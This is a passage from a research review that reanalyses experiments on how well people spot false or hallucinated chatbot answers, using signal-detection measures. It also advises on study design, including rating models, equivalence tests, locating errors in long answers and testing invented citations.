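| With both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

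Two of the d′ values are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. People's own guesses tended to be wrong, so they found the false answers more plausible than the true ones. All four values would probably be higher with other questions, so the differences between them are more informative than the values themselves.

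Explanations made people accept more true and false answers alike, much as the richer displays did in the used-car experiment. They raised c by about 0.25, with or without sources. An explanation could in principle expose a false answer, but here the researchers produced the explanations for false answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct. Whether an answer came with a fluent explanation was therefore unrelated to whether it was true.

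Sources did the opposite, raising d′ by about 0.48 for answers without an explanation (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.78, treating the judgments as independent) and hardly changing c. The links came from Perplexity AI, an AI search engine, and mostly led to accurate pages, even when the answer above them was false. A participant who opened a link below a false answer could therefore find that the page contradicted it.

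Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. The next table splits the answers that had sources by whether the participant clicked on one, and the d′ values are again calculated.

| | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 19.5% | 27.3% | −0.26 |
| Sources offered, none clicked | 24.2% | 25.2% | −0.03 |
| At least one clicked | 37.0% | 18.3% | 0.57 |

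Participants chose whether to click, and those who did may already have been more careful, so reading the sources may not explain all of the difference between the last two rows. Even those who clicked accepted 63 percent of the false answers.

A link can also affect people who don't open it. Some participants wrote that an answer with sources seemed more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta's answer when it had no sources. Neither reaction helped in this experiment, because true and false answers came with sources equally often. If a chatbot's links led to pages that didn't support its answers, they would still make the answers seem more credible to such users, but would give them no way to correct the answers.

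Three of the twelve explanations for false answers contradicted themselves. One included populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half, but ended with the claim that it was more than two thirds. A contradiction is a good clue because anyone can spot it without knowing the subject. Participants still accepted 69.7 percent of the false answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3 percent of those with a consistent one.

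None of the explanations for true answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate for this clue. If chatbots sometimes contradict themselves while getting the answer right, readers who treat every contradiction as proof of an error will reject some true answers.

### Arguments for and against

An explanation that argues only for its answer may just be persuasive, so an obvious remedy is to add arguments against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried this with problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow the arguments but usually couldn't solve the problems, and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, half of them right.

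One group of 25 saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

The acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues published don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw both sides rejected 53.1 percent of wrong answers and 32.3 percent of right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.54. People who saw the reasoning trace rejected 46.0 percent of wrong answers and 25.0 percent of right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.57. Both groups judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly, but the trace group accepted answers more readily, with a c of 0.39 compared with 0.19 for the two-sided group.

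By the same calculation, d′ was 0.16 for people who saw the answer alone, 0.39 for those with the summary and 0.44 for those with the one-sided argument. Each group judged only about 100 answers of each kind, so differences of less than about 0.5 could be due to chance, and every difference in this experiment was smaller than that. The results are compatible with all four types of explanation helping somewhat or with none helping.

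Asking people whether an explanation helped them would not show whether it helped them judge answers correctly. Participants called the one-sided argument helpful 83 percent of the time and the reasoning trace 56.5 percent of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly.

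### Marks of uncertainty

A chatbot could also mark each answer to show its confidence. If its confidence is usually lower when it is wrong, the mark is a clue to whether that particular answer is right, and users can see it without clicking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three kinds of mark with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, four of which GPT-4o mini had answered wrongly.

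One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step. A third saw individual words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty about each one. A comparison group saw none of these. All the groups could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

d′ and c in this table are calculations from the estimated rates at which people agreed with right and wrong answers.

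| | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 48.3% | 17.3% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Score for the whole answer | 44.9% | 23.4% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Score for each step | 48.1% | 18.0% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Shaded words | 42.7% | 11.4% | 1.02 | 0.69 |

None of the marks clearly improved detection. Differences in d′ of less than about 0.4 could be chance here, and Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant evidence that any mark changed the gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones. The shaded words, which were meant to encourage caution, significantly increased agreement overall.

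The marks may have contained too little information. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to show users what current methods produce, so they didn't select answers on which the model's uncertainty was a good guide to correctness. Models are often confident when they are wrong. Shaded words can also mislead because they show how uncertain the model was about the next word, and that uncertainty may only reflect a choice between two ways of putting the same fact.

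Scores for each step also discouraged people from checking. Participants opened links on about 32 percent of questions and searched the web on 25 percent when they saw these scores, compared with 56 and 34 percent without marks. They still detected false answers about as well. Either the scores made up for the missing checks, or checking did little good on questions this hard. One participant who had searched the web carefully and felt very confident in the result got half the questions right, the same as guessing would give.

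If checking helps, as it seems to have done in the search experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a mark that people use instead of checking could leave them worse off. A designer would need to compare the mark with checking, not just with an unmarked answer.

### When the clue is wrong

The most direct clue is a second system's verdict on the answer. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested such verdicts on political news. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 headlines, half of them true, and asked some participants whether each was accurate and others whether they would share it. One group saw a fact check by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) under every headline, a second could choose whether to open one, a third saw fact checks written by people, and a fourth saw none.

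ChatGPT's verdicts were lopsided.

| | Labelled true | Labelled false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines (20) | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| False headlines (20) | 0 | 18 | 2 |

These labels were informative enough that a participant who rejected exactly the headlines ChatGPT labelled false would have had a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, a d′ of 2.12. Yet participants who saw the labels under every headline did no better than those who saw none. Their discernment score was 4.5 percentage points lower (95 percent CI −10 to +1).

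DeVerna and colleagues report only two significant changes in belief, both harmful. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly labelled false fell by nearly 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines on which its answer was uncertain rose by 9 points.

In this experiment, 13 of the 15 headlines labeled "unsure" were true, so a person who had noticed the pattern would have been right to believe headlines with that label more. The second result is therefore not clearly an error by the participants, though it looks like one. Only two of the "unsure" headlines were false, so their particular content may also have affected the result.

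Fact checks by people raised the discernment score by 18 points, and nearly 16 of those came from greater belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the twenty true headlines, so it rarely offered that kind of help. Newer models may confirm far more. Participants also knew when a fact check came from ChatGPT, while those who saw the human ones were told only that they would receive fact-checking information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

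Users would gain little from being able to choose when to see ChatGPT's verdicts. Participants with that option viewed them about equally often for true and false headlines, and most opened either nearly all of them or only a few.

### Answers the system withholds

A system can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which removes false answers before anyone has to detect them. Suppose a chatbot would get 20 of 100 answers wrong, and it withholds 10 of those and 8 of the right ones. Users then see 82 answers, of which 12 percent are false, and they benefit even if they can't tell true from false at all.

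Their d′ may still go down, because the remaining false answers are the ones the chatbot was confident about, and those may be the hardest to spot. Users who know that it withholds answers when unsure may also trust whatever it does tell them, in which case any false answer it gives will do more harm.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how an AI's abstaining affects trust. They had 455 people make eight personal-finance decisions. One group got advice on every decision. The other was told that the system would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it showed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the system recommended.

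Among people who rated their own financial expertise highly, acceptance of advice was 38 percent in the group that always got it and 53 percent in the group whose system sometimes withheld it. Among everyone else, acceptance was 73 percent in the first group and 68 percent in the second. The difference between the two kinds of user was significant. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgment, and that fewer interruptions make them more willing to listen.

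All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results can't show whether withholding answers changes people's ability to spot bad ones. The system also withheld advice at random, so its silence gave people no information about the decision. And the advice on the last two decisions sometimes recommended one good option to a person who had already chosen another, so declining it wasn't always a mistake. The results do suggest that withholding advice can shift people's threshold for accepting it, raising it for some and lowering it for others. An experiment on detection would need a system that withholds its doubtful answers but still gets some of the rest wrong.

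### A polite chatbot

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that a polite tone helped students pick out a chatbot's false answers, although the tone was the same for every answer and so shouldn't have helped. The students took a quiz of 30 hard questions with four options each. A simulated chatbot gave 120 of them a right answer to 21 questions and a false one to 9. It used a neutral tone with 68 of these students and added polite phrases such as "with respect" for the other 52. Another 76 students worked without AI.

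According to the paper, politeness made students slightly more sensitive to false answers and gave them a more cautious bias. The first claim seems to understate the effect, and the second is misleading, because both rest on hit and false-alarm rates that can't be what the text describes.

The paper counts accepting a right answer as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. It gives a hit rate of 0.64 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25 for the neutral chatbot, and 0.62 and 0.20 for the polite one. The text describes these as shares of the right answers and of the wrong answers. If so, students with the polite chatbot accepted 62 percent of its right answers and rejected 80 percent of its wrong ones. Even if they had known the correct option every time they rejected a wrong answer, their quiz score could not have been higher than:

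0.70 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.674

Students with the polite chatbot scored 0.69. Those with the neutral chatbot scored 0.68, against a ceiling of 0.673. Rounding could just about explain why the neutral group exceeded its ceiling, but not why the polite group did. Students are also unlikely to have always been right when they rejected a wrong answer, since those without AI got only 39 percent of the questions right.

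A note to the paper's table of results defines the same figures as shares of trials. If "trials" means all 30 questions, the figures are consistent. Students with the polite chatbot would then have followed a right answer on 62 percent of questions, out of a possible 70 percent, and a wrong one on 20 percent, out of a possible 30 percent. Their score would lie between 0.62 and 0.72. Dividing the published figures by 0.70 for right answers and 0.30 for wrong ones gives the rates of acceptance. The rest of this table uses those rates and counts rejecting a false answer as a hit.

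| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 0.64 / 0.70 = 91% | 0.62 / 0.70 = 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.25 / 0.30 = 83% | 0.20 / 0.30 = 67% |
| Hit rate | 17% | 33% |
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 11% |
| d′ | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| c | 1.17 | 0.82 |

The published measures of skill (A′) and bias (B″) appear to come from the figures before this conversion. The paper gives an A′ of 0.79 for the neutral chatbot and 0.80 for the polite one, and a B″ of 0.10 and 0.20. The unconverted figures give nearly the same values, 0.78 and 0.80 for A′ and 0.10 and 0.19 for B″. The converted rates give an A′ of only 0.64 and 0.73.

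On this reading, students were much worse at spotting false answers than the paper suggests, but politeness helped them more. Both groups leaned strongly towards accepting answers. The polite chatbot's users leaned less by the measure c, but would lean slightly more by B″, which also depends on sensitivity. All these figures are for group averages and come from the authors' manuscript, so the journal version may differ.

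The paper's test for wrong answers still holds after the conversion, because every student saw nine wrong answers and dividing every student's figure by nine doesn't affect the result. Students accepted significantly fewer wrong answers from the polite chatbot. They also accepted slightly fewer right answers from it, but that drop was not significant, though it could be as large as about 7 percentage points. Neither group scored above 0.70, which a student would have scored by accepting every answer unread.

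Pak and colleagues suggest that the polite wording made students pay more attention, and those students did rate the quiz as more mentally demanding. Like a warning, the wording could raise d′ by making students read more closely, without giving them any clue about particular answers.

But the polite wording may have contained clues. Pak and colleagues had a chatbot rewrite each answer, which changed more than the tone. In their example, the neutral version of a false answer credits Hearst Castle in California to an invented Italian immigrant. The polite version adds that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", while the polite version of the true answer has no such hint of doubt. If many of the rewritten false answers contained similar hints, students may have been responding to those rather than to the politeness. Adding the same polite phrases to otherwise unchanged answers would separate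 the two explanations.

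## Designing a study that separates the two

Choices made before anyone takes part largely determine whether a study can separate better detection from general distrust. In the politeness experiment by Pak and colleagues, rewriting the answers may have added hints to the false ones. Checking the wording beforehand could have shown whether it did.

### Choosing the answers

A study needs true and false answers to the same questions. Otherwise, people may reject the false answers because those questions were harder or stranger. Each participant should also see only one answer to each question. Nahar and colleagues met both conditions in their 2024 experiment. They had the errors written on request, so they could control how subtle the errors were.

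However, the wording of errors written on request can reveal that they are false. The subtle fabrication that changed white to pale violet, for example, also added the word "surprisingly". If many fabrications contain such words and the true answers don't, participants can do well by reacting to style. Researchers can test for this by blanking out the facts and asking other people to guess which answers are false. If they guess better than chance, the wording helps identify the false answers.

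Errors that a model makes on its own are closer to what users encounter than errors it is asked to make. To get matched pairs of true and false answers, a researcher can ask the model each question many times and keep the questions that it answered both correctly and incorrectly. This leaves out the errors a model makes every time, which may be the most convincing ones. A study that uses both natural and requested errors, and reports them separately, would show whether the type of error affects the results.

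Researchers also have to confirm that the false answers are false. Nahar and colleagues kept a question only if two language models agreed that neither fabricated answer entailed the correct one. This test is weak because a true but incomplete answer doesn't entail the correct one either. A person should check each false answer against a source, as Nahar and colleagues did for the true ones.

The paper should report the share of false answers and what participants were told about it. Ideally, the share should vary between participants, with half the answers false for some and one in ten false for others. A study needs more participants when false answers are rare. If each person judges 20 answers and rejects 60 percent of the false ones and 20 percent of the true ones, a study with two false answers per person needs about two and a half times as many people to estimate d′ as precisely as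 a study with ten.

### What to do with "unsure"

Nahar and colleagues never counted the middle rating, "unsure", as correct. Only two of the five ratings were correct for any answer, true or false, so someone who picked ratings at random would be correct 40 percent of the time on both kinds.

This guessing level is easy to misuse. Without a warning, participants rejected about 25 percent of subtle fabrications but only about 9 percent of true answers, which gives a d′ of 0.70. The paper describes results like this as near or below chance, but a hit rate below 40 percent can't show that people are guessing unless the false-alarm rate is about as high.

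Random ratings can produce a negative d′ if a researcher scores "unsure" as wrong for every answer, because it then counts as rejecting true answers and accepting false ones. Suppose a guesser rates 40 percent of answers true, 40 percent false and 20 percent "unsure", whether or not the answers are true. The hit rate is then 40 percent, the false-alarm rate is 60 percent, and d′ is −0.51 instead of 0. A researcher can count "unsure" as acceptance or rejection, but the rule has to be the same for true and false answers.

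It is better not to split the ratings at all. A rating model estimates four thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring ratings, and uses every response. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, suggest a version that also lets the curves for true and false items differ in width.

The rating labels can also be ambiguous. A person who notices that white has become pale violet in an otherwise correct answer could reasonably call it "somewhat accurate", which is a 4 and counts as a miss. This may explain some of the poor detection of subtle fabrications. Asking "Does this answer contain a false statement?" would remove the ambiguity. Researchers could also leave out the middle rating and ask separately whether the person would check the answer, although that takes away an option people have in ordinary life.

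### One model for sensitivity and bias

Zloteanu and Vuorre work on lie detection, where researchers have often run separate analyses of accuracy and bias. They recommend a single regression on the individual judgments instead. For a study in which some people see a warning and every question has a true and a false version, the model could be:

z(P) = b₀ + b₁X + b₂W + b₃XW + (u₀ + u₁X) + (v₀ + v₁X + v₂W + v₃XW)

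P is the probability that a particular person rejects a particular answer. X is +½ if the answer is false and −½ if it is true. W is 1 if the person saw the warning and 0 if not. Statisticians call this a probit mixed model. "Probit" refers to the function z, and "mixed" means the model combines average effects with differences between people and questions.

The four b terms describe the average effects:

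- b₀, the intercept, is −c without the warning, so a higher value means a greater readiness to reject.
- b₁ is d′ without the warning.
- b₂ is the fall in c that the warning causes.
- b₃, the interaction, is the change in d′.

The u terms let each person have her own threshold and sensitivity. The v terms do the same for each question, and also let the warning work better on some questions than on others. The model treats both sets as draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates their widths.

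For the reader who rejects 60 percent of false answers and 20 percent of true ones, b₀ is −0.29 and b₁ is 1.10. The table shows how two warnings would affect her.

| Rejections after the warning | b₂ | b₃ | Change in z(F), which is b₂ − ½b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% of false answers, 29% of true ones | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 71% of false answers, 20% of true ones | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0 |

In the second row, b₂ rises even though she rejects no more true answers than before, because the midpoint from which c is measured has moved. A positive b₂ therefore does not prove blanket skepticism. The last column shows the effect on true answers alone. Researchers can estimate this effect directly by coding X as 0 for true answers and 1 for false ones, which makes b₂ the change in z(F).

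Sultan, Tump and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to 256,337 judgments of news headlines by 11,561 Americans (*Susceptibility to online misinformation*, 2024). Average d′ was 1.19, with no clear lean towards answering "true" or "false". More educated people were not clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones (the estimate was slightly positive, with an interval that reached zero), but they accepted more headlines of both kinds. A study that showed only false headlines would have made them look more gullible. Women were slightly more inclined than men to call headlines false, with no detectable difference in d′.

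A simpler analysis, using the percentage of correct judgments, often gives similar results. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 lie-detection experiments and found that this percentage correlated almost perfectly with sensitivity. But different analyses of the same data could give inconsistent results, and the percentage correct can't show whether an intervention made people more suspicious.

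### Why pooling people distorts d′

Suppose everyone has the same d′ but people's thresholds vary, following a bell curve with standard deviation s. A researcher who pools all the judgments will get, on average:

pooled d′ = d′ / √(1 + s²)

With a true d′ of 1.10 and an s of 0.3, the pooled figure is 1.05. If some people take a warning very seriously and others ignore it, so that s rises to 0.8, the pooled figure falls to 0.86. The researcher then concludes that the warning made people worse at detection, although nobody's sensitivity changed.

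Adding participants won't fix this, because averaging over people or items that differ distorts the estimates from such models however much data there is (Pratte and Rouder, 2011). Calculating d′ separately for each person avoids averaging over people but still averages over questions, some of which seem more suspicious than others whichever version people see. Any d′ calculated from published averages, including those for the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, is probably too low for the same reason.

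Ignoring these differences also makes results look too precise. Zloteanu and Vuorre illustrate their method with simulated data modelled on a real experiment. In the data, 106 people each judge 40 videos. Average d′ is 0.004, with a 95 percent interval from −0.35 to 0.38. If all 4,240 judgments were independent, the interval would extend only about 0.08 on either side of the average.

Comparisons between groups are usually less affected, provided both groups judge the same answers. A false answer that fools nearly everyone lowers d′ in both groups, so its effect largely cancels out when the groups are compared. But the warning may help with some questions and not others, so a study with few questions still can't support a claim about chatbot answers in general. A study can include many questions without giving all of them to every participant. Nahar and colleagues used 54 questions but gave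 each person only 18.

### Too few answers per person

With twelve false answers and six true ones, as in that experiment, the standard error of one person's d′ is roughly 0.7. A person whose true value is 1.10 could easily score 0.4 or 1.8, so researchers shouldn't use such scores to pick out skilled individuals.

Small numbers of trials also make rates of 0 and 100 percent common, and the usual corrections for these can bias d′. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, simulated experiments of 20 to 400 trials. The log-linear correction was generally less biased and always underestimated d′, while replacing only the extreme rates could bias it in either direction.

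The bias was worst for people with extreme thresholds. In one simulation, a person with a d′ of 1 rejected 95 percent of true items and had a 99.6 percent chance of rejecting each false one. In most runs of 100 trials, she rejected every false item, so the correction for extreme rates capped her estimated d′, which averaged only 0.56. A warning that pushed people towards rejecting everything could therefore appear to reduce their sensitivity when it had only moved their threshold.

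Hautus recommends ratings partly because they make extreme rates less common. A mixed model avoids the correction because it estimates each person's values partly from everyone else's. This makes the estimates more stable, but it pulls unusual people's estimates towards the average, and it can't make up for too few judgments overall.

### Ruling out harm to true answers

If the true answers in a study are obviously true, hardly anyone will reject them, even after becoming more suspicious. Suppose a warning lowers everyone's threshold for rejecting an answer by 0.3 standard deviations. If people rejected 2 percent of the obvious true answers before the warning, they will now reject 4 percent, whereas a rejection rate of 30 percent for less obvious ones will rise to 41 percent. The shift in threshold is the same, but with the obvious answers the researcher needs about four times as many judgments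 to measure it equally well.

Average ratings have a similar ceiling. Someone who is completely sure of an answer and someone who is only fairly sure may both rate it 5, so a small loss of confidence doesn't show. A study should therefore include surprising truths, such as that one tigress killed more people than any other individual animal. Researchers can run a pilot study to find true answers that a fair number of people doubt.

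Even with good test items, a study needs an equivalence test to show that a warning does no appreciable harm. The researcher sets the largest acceptable rise in rejected true answers in advance, then checks whether the data rule out a larger one. If only harm matters, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rise must be below that limit.

The limit can come from the costs of the two mistakes. If p is the share of answers that are false in everyday use, a warning does more good than harm as long as:

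rise in F < [p / (1 − p)] × cost ratio × rise in H

Whether a warning is worthwhile depends partly on how much worse it is to accept a false answer than to reject a true one. In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the warning raised the hit rate by 7.8 percentage points. If 5 percent of everyday answers are false and both mistakes are equally bad, the warning is worthwhile only if it raises the false-alarm rate by less than 0.4 points. If accepting a false answer is five times as bad, the limit is 2.1 points.

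If the judgments are treated as independent, their data put the upper bound at about 1.2 points, though the real bound is somewhat higher. A bound of 1.2 points would pass at a cost ratio of five and fail at a ratio of one. A proper test would have set the limit before the data came in, based on the smallest gain in hits worth having.

If people normally reject 10 percent of true answers and the limit is 2 percentage points, the study needs about 2,800 judgments of true answers in each group to give a harmless warning an 80 percent chance of passing the test. At six true answers per person, that is roughly 460 people per group, before allowing for differences between people and questions.

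Zloteanu and Vuorre describe a Bayesian version, in which the researcher sets a range of effects too small to matter and checks how much of the effect's estimated distribution falls inside it. They use −0.1 to 0.1 as an illustration and stress that a real study needs to justify its choice of range. In their example with three training groups, no comparison clearly showed either an effect or the absence of one. A test for harm should apply the range to the false-alarm rate rather than d′, because a warning can make people reject many more true answers without changing d′.

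### Long answers with one false claim

A chatbot often replies with several paragraphs in which one statement is wrong. If participants judge only the whole answer, a person can reject it for the wrong reason, and the researcher will still count the rejection as a hit.

Radiologists have a similar problem, because an X-ray may contain no lesion, one or several. *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (2025) describes their solution, the free-response method, in which the radiologist marks every suspicious place and rates their confidence in each mark. In a study of chatbots, participants would highlight every statement they thought was false and say how sure they were of each.

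The researcher can then calculate, at each level of confidence, the share of false claims that people correctly highlighted and the rate of false marks, which is the number of highlights on true statements divided by the number of answers. Plotting the first against the second gives the free-response ROC curve. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of low-dose CT scans, points out that the rate of false marks has no upper limit, since a reader can mark any number of harmless spots. The area under the curve therefore has no fixed maximum.

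Another version avoids this by counting only the most confident false mark on each image. The horizontal axis is then the share of error-free images with at least one false mark, which can't exceed 100 percent. The area under this curve measures how well people find errors without objecting to correct answers.

The invented figures below show why it matters which statement a reader highlights. Two readers each see 20 answers, 10 of which contain one false claim, and highlight one statement in every answer they reject.

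| | Reader who finds the error | Reader who senses that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a false claim rejected | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Error-free answers rejected | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| False claims located | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| False marks per answer | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Both readers have a d′ of 1.68 for whole answers, but the first can usually correct the mistake and keep the rest of the answer, while the second has to discard the whole answer or check every line. Researchers can report both how well readers detect false answers and how well they locate the mistakes. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* similarly gives separate figures for cancer cases flagged and lesions correctly located.

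The researcher must decide beforehand which highlights count as correct. *Investigation of viewing procedures for interpretation of breast tomosynthesis image volumes* accepted a mark within 1.5 degrees of the lesion's edge and within three image slices above or below. For text, the rule might require a highlight to include the false words and cover no more than one sentence. Without a length limit, a participant could get credit for every error by highlighting the whole answer.

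Text also causes difficulties that X-rays don't. A false premise can make several later sentences false, and the researcher has to decide whether to count these as one error or several. An answer can also mislead by leaving something out, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Participants can't highlight missing text, so they need another way to report it.

Asking people to rate every statement would simplify the analysis, because each statement could be an item in the mixed model, grouped by answer. But it would make them examine sentences they would normally skim, so the study would overstate how many errors they find in ordinary reading.

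### Errors of differing severity

If obvious and subtle errors are combined into a single d′, its value depends on how many of each the researcher included. It is better to report a hit rate for each kind and compare both with the same false-alarm rate. The mixed model then has separate terms for obvious and subtle errors instead of one term for all false answers, and each has its own interaction with the warning.

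The errors that are easiest to notice are not always the most harmful. Few people would believe a chatbot's claim that Napoleon was more than seven feet tall, and believing it would do no harm, but a misplaced decimal point in a dose is easy to miss and could kill someone. If a warning helps people catch only obvious, harmless errors, the average hit rate will rise with little benefit to anyone. Researchers should have experts rate the possible harm of each error before the study starts.

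When one answer contains several errors, some need to count more than others. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* gives every lesion a weight, and each patient's weights add up to 1, so patients with many lesions don't dominate the result. In an AI answer, a wrong dose could have a weight of 0.9 and a misspelt name 0.1. But because each answer's weights add up to 1, an answer whose only error is a misspelt name counts as much as one whose only error is a lethal dose. Weighting within answers therefore doesn't replace separate results for harmful and harmless errors.

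### Invented citations

A search can usually settle whether a cited source exists. It can't settle whether the source supports the claim, which requires reading it.

| The citation | Looking it up | Reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Source doesn't exist | Usually reveals the problem | Not possible |
| Source exists but doesn't support the claim | Finds nothing wrong | Can reveal the problem |
| Source exists and supports the claim | Finds nothing wrong | Confirms the claim |

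A study of citations needs three kinds: invented ones, real ones that don't support the claim, and sound ones. Without the second kind, someone who only checked whether each cited paper existed would get a perfect score. But if 100 citations in daily use included 10 invented ones, 15 real ones that don't support the claim, and 75 sound ones, that person would catch only 10 of the 25 bad citations, a hit rate of 40 percent.

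A chatbot can attach an invented source to a true claim, and a participant who judges the claim by its source may wrongly call it false. The study should therefore ask participants separately whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether the claim is true.

When a search gives a nearly certain answer, d′ mostly measures whether people searched. It is then more useful to report how often they searched, how often they opened the source and what they concluded. Searches can also produce false alarms, for instance when a real source is hard to find because the chatbot got its year or title slightly wrong.

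### What a paper should report

- How the researchers produced and checked the true and false answers, what share were false, and what participants heard about that share.
- The number of participants, the number of different questions, and how many true and false answers each person judged.
- The share of true answers rejected and the share of false answers rejected in each group, with the denominators stated (their absence made the results of Pak and colleagues hard to interpret).
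- Every rating category, including "unsure", separately for true and false answers.
- The changes in d′ and c, with intervals that allow for differences between people and between questions.
- The largest acceptable rise in rejected true answers, fixed in advance, and whether the data rule out a larger one.
- For long answers, the share of false claims located and the number of false marks per answer.
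- The individual judgments, so that other researchers can repeat the analysis with a different threshold or model.
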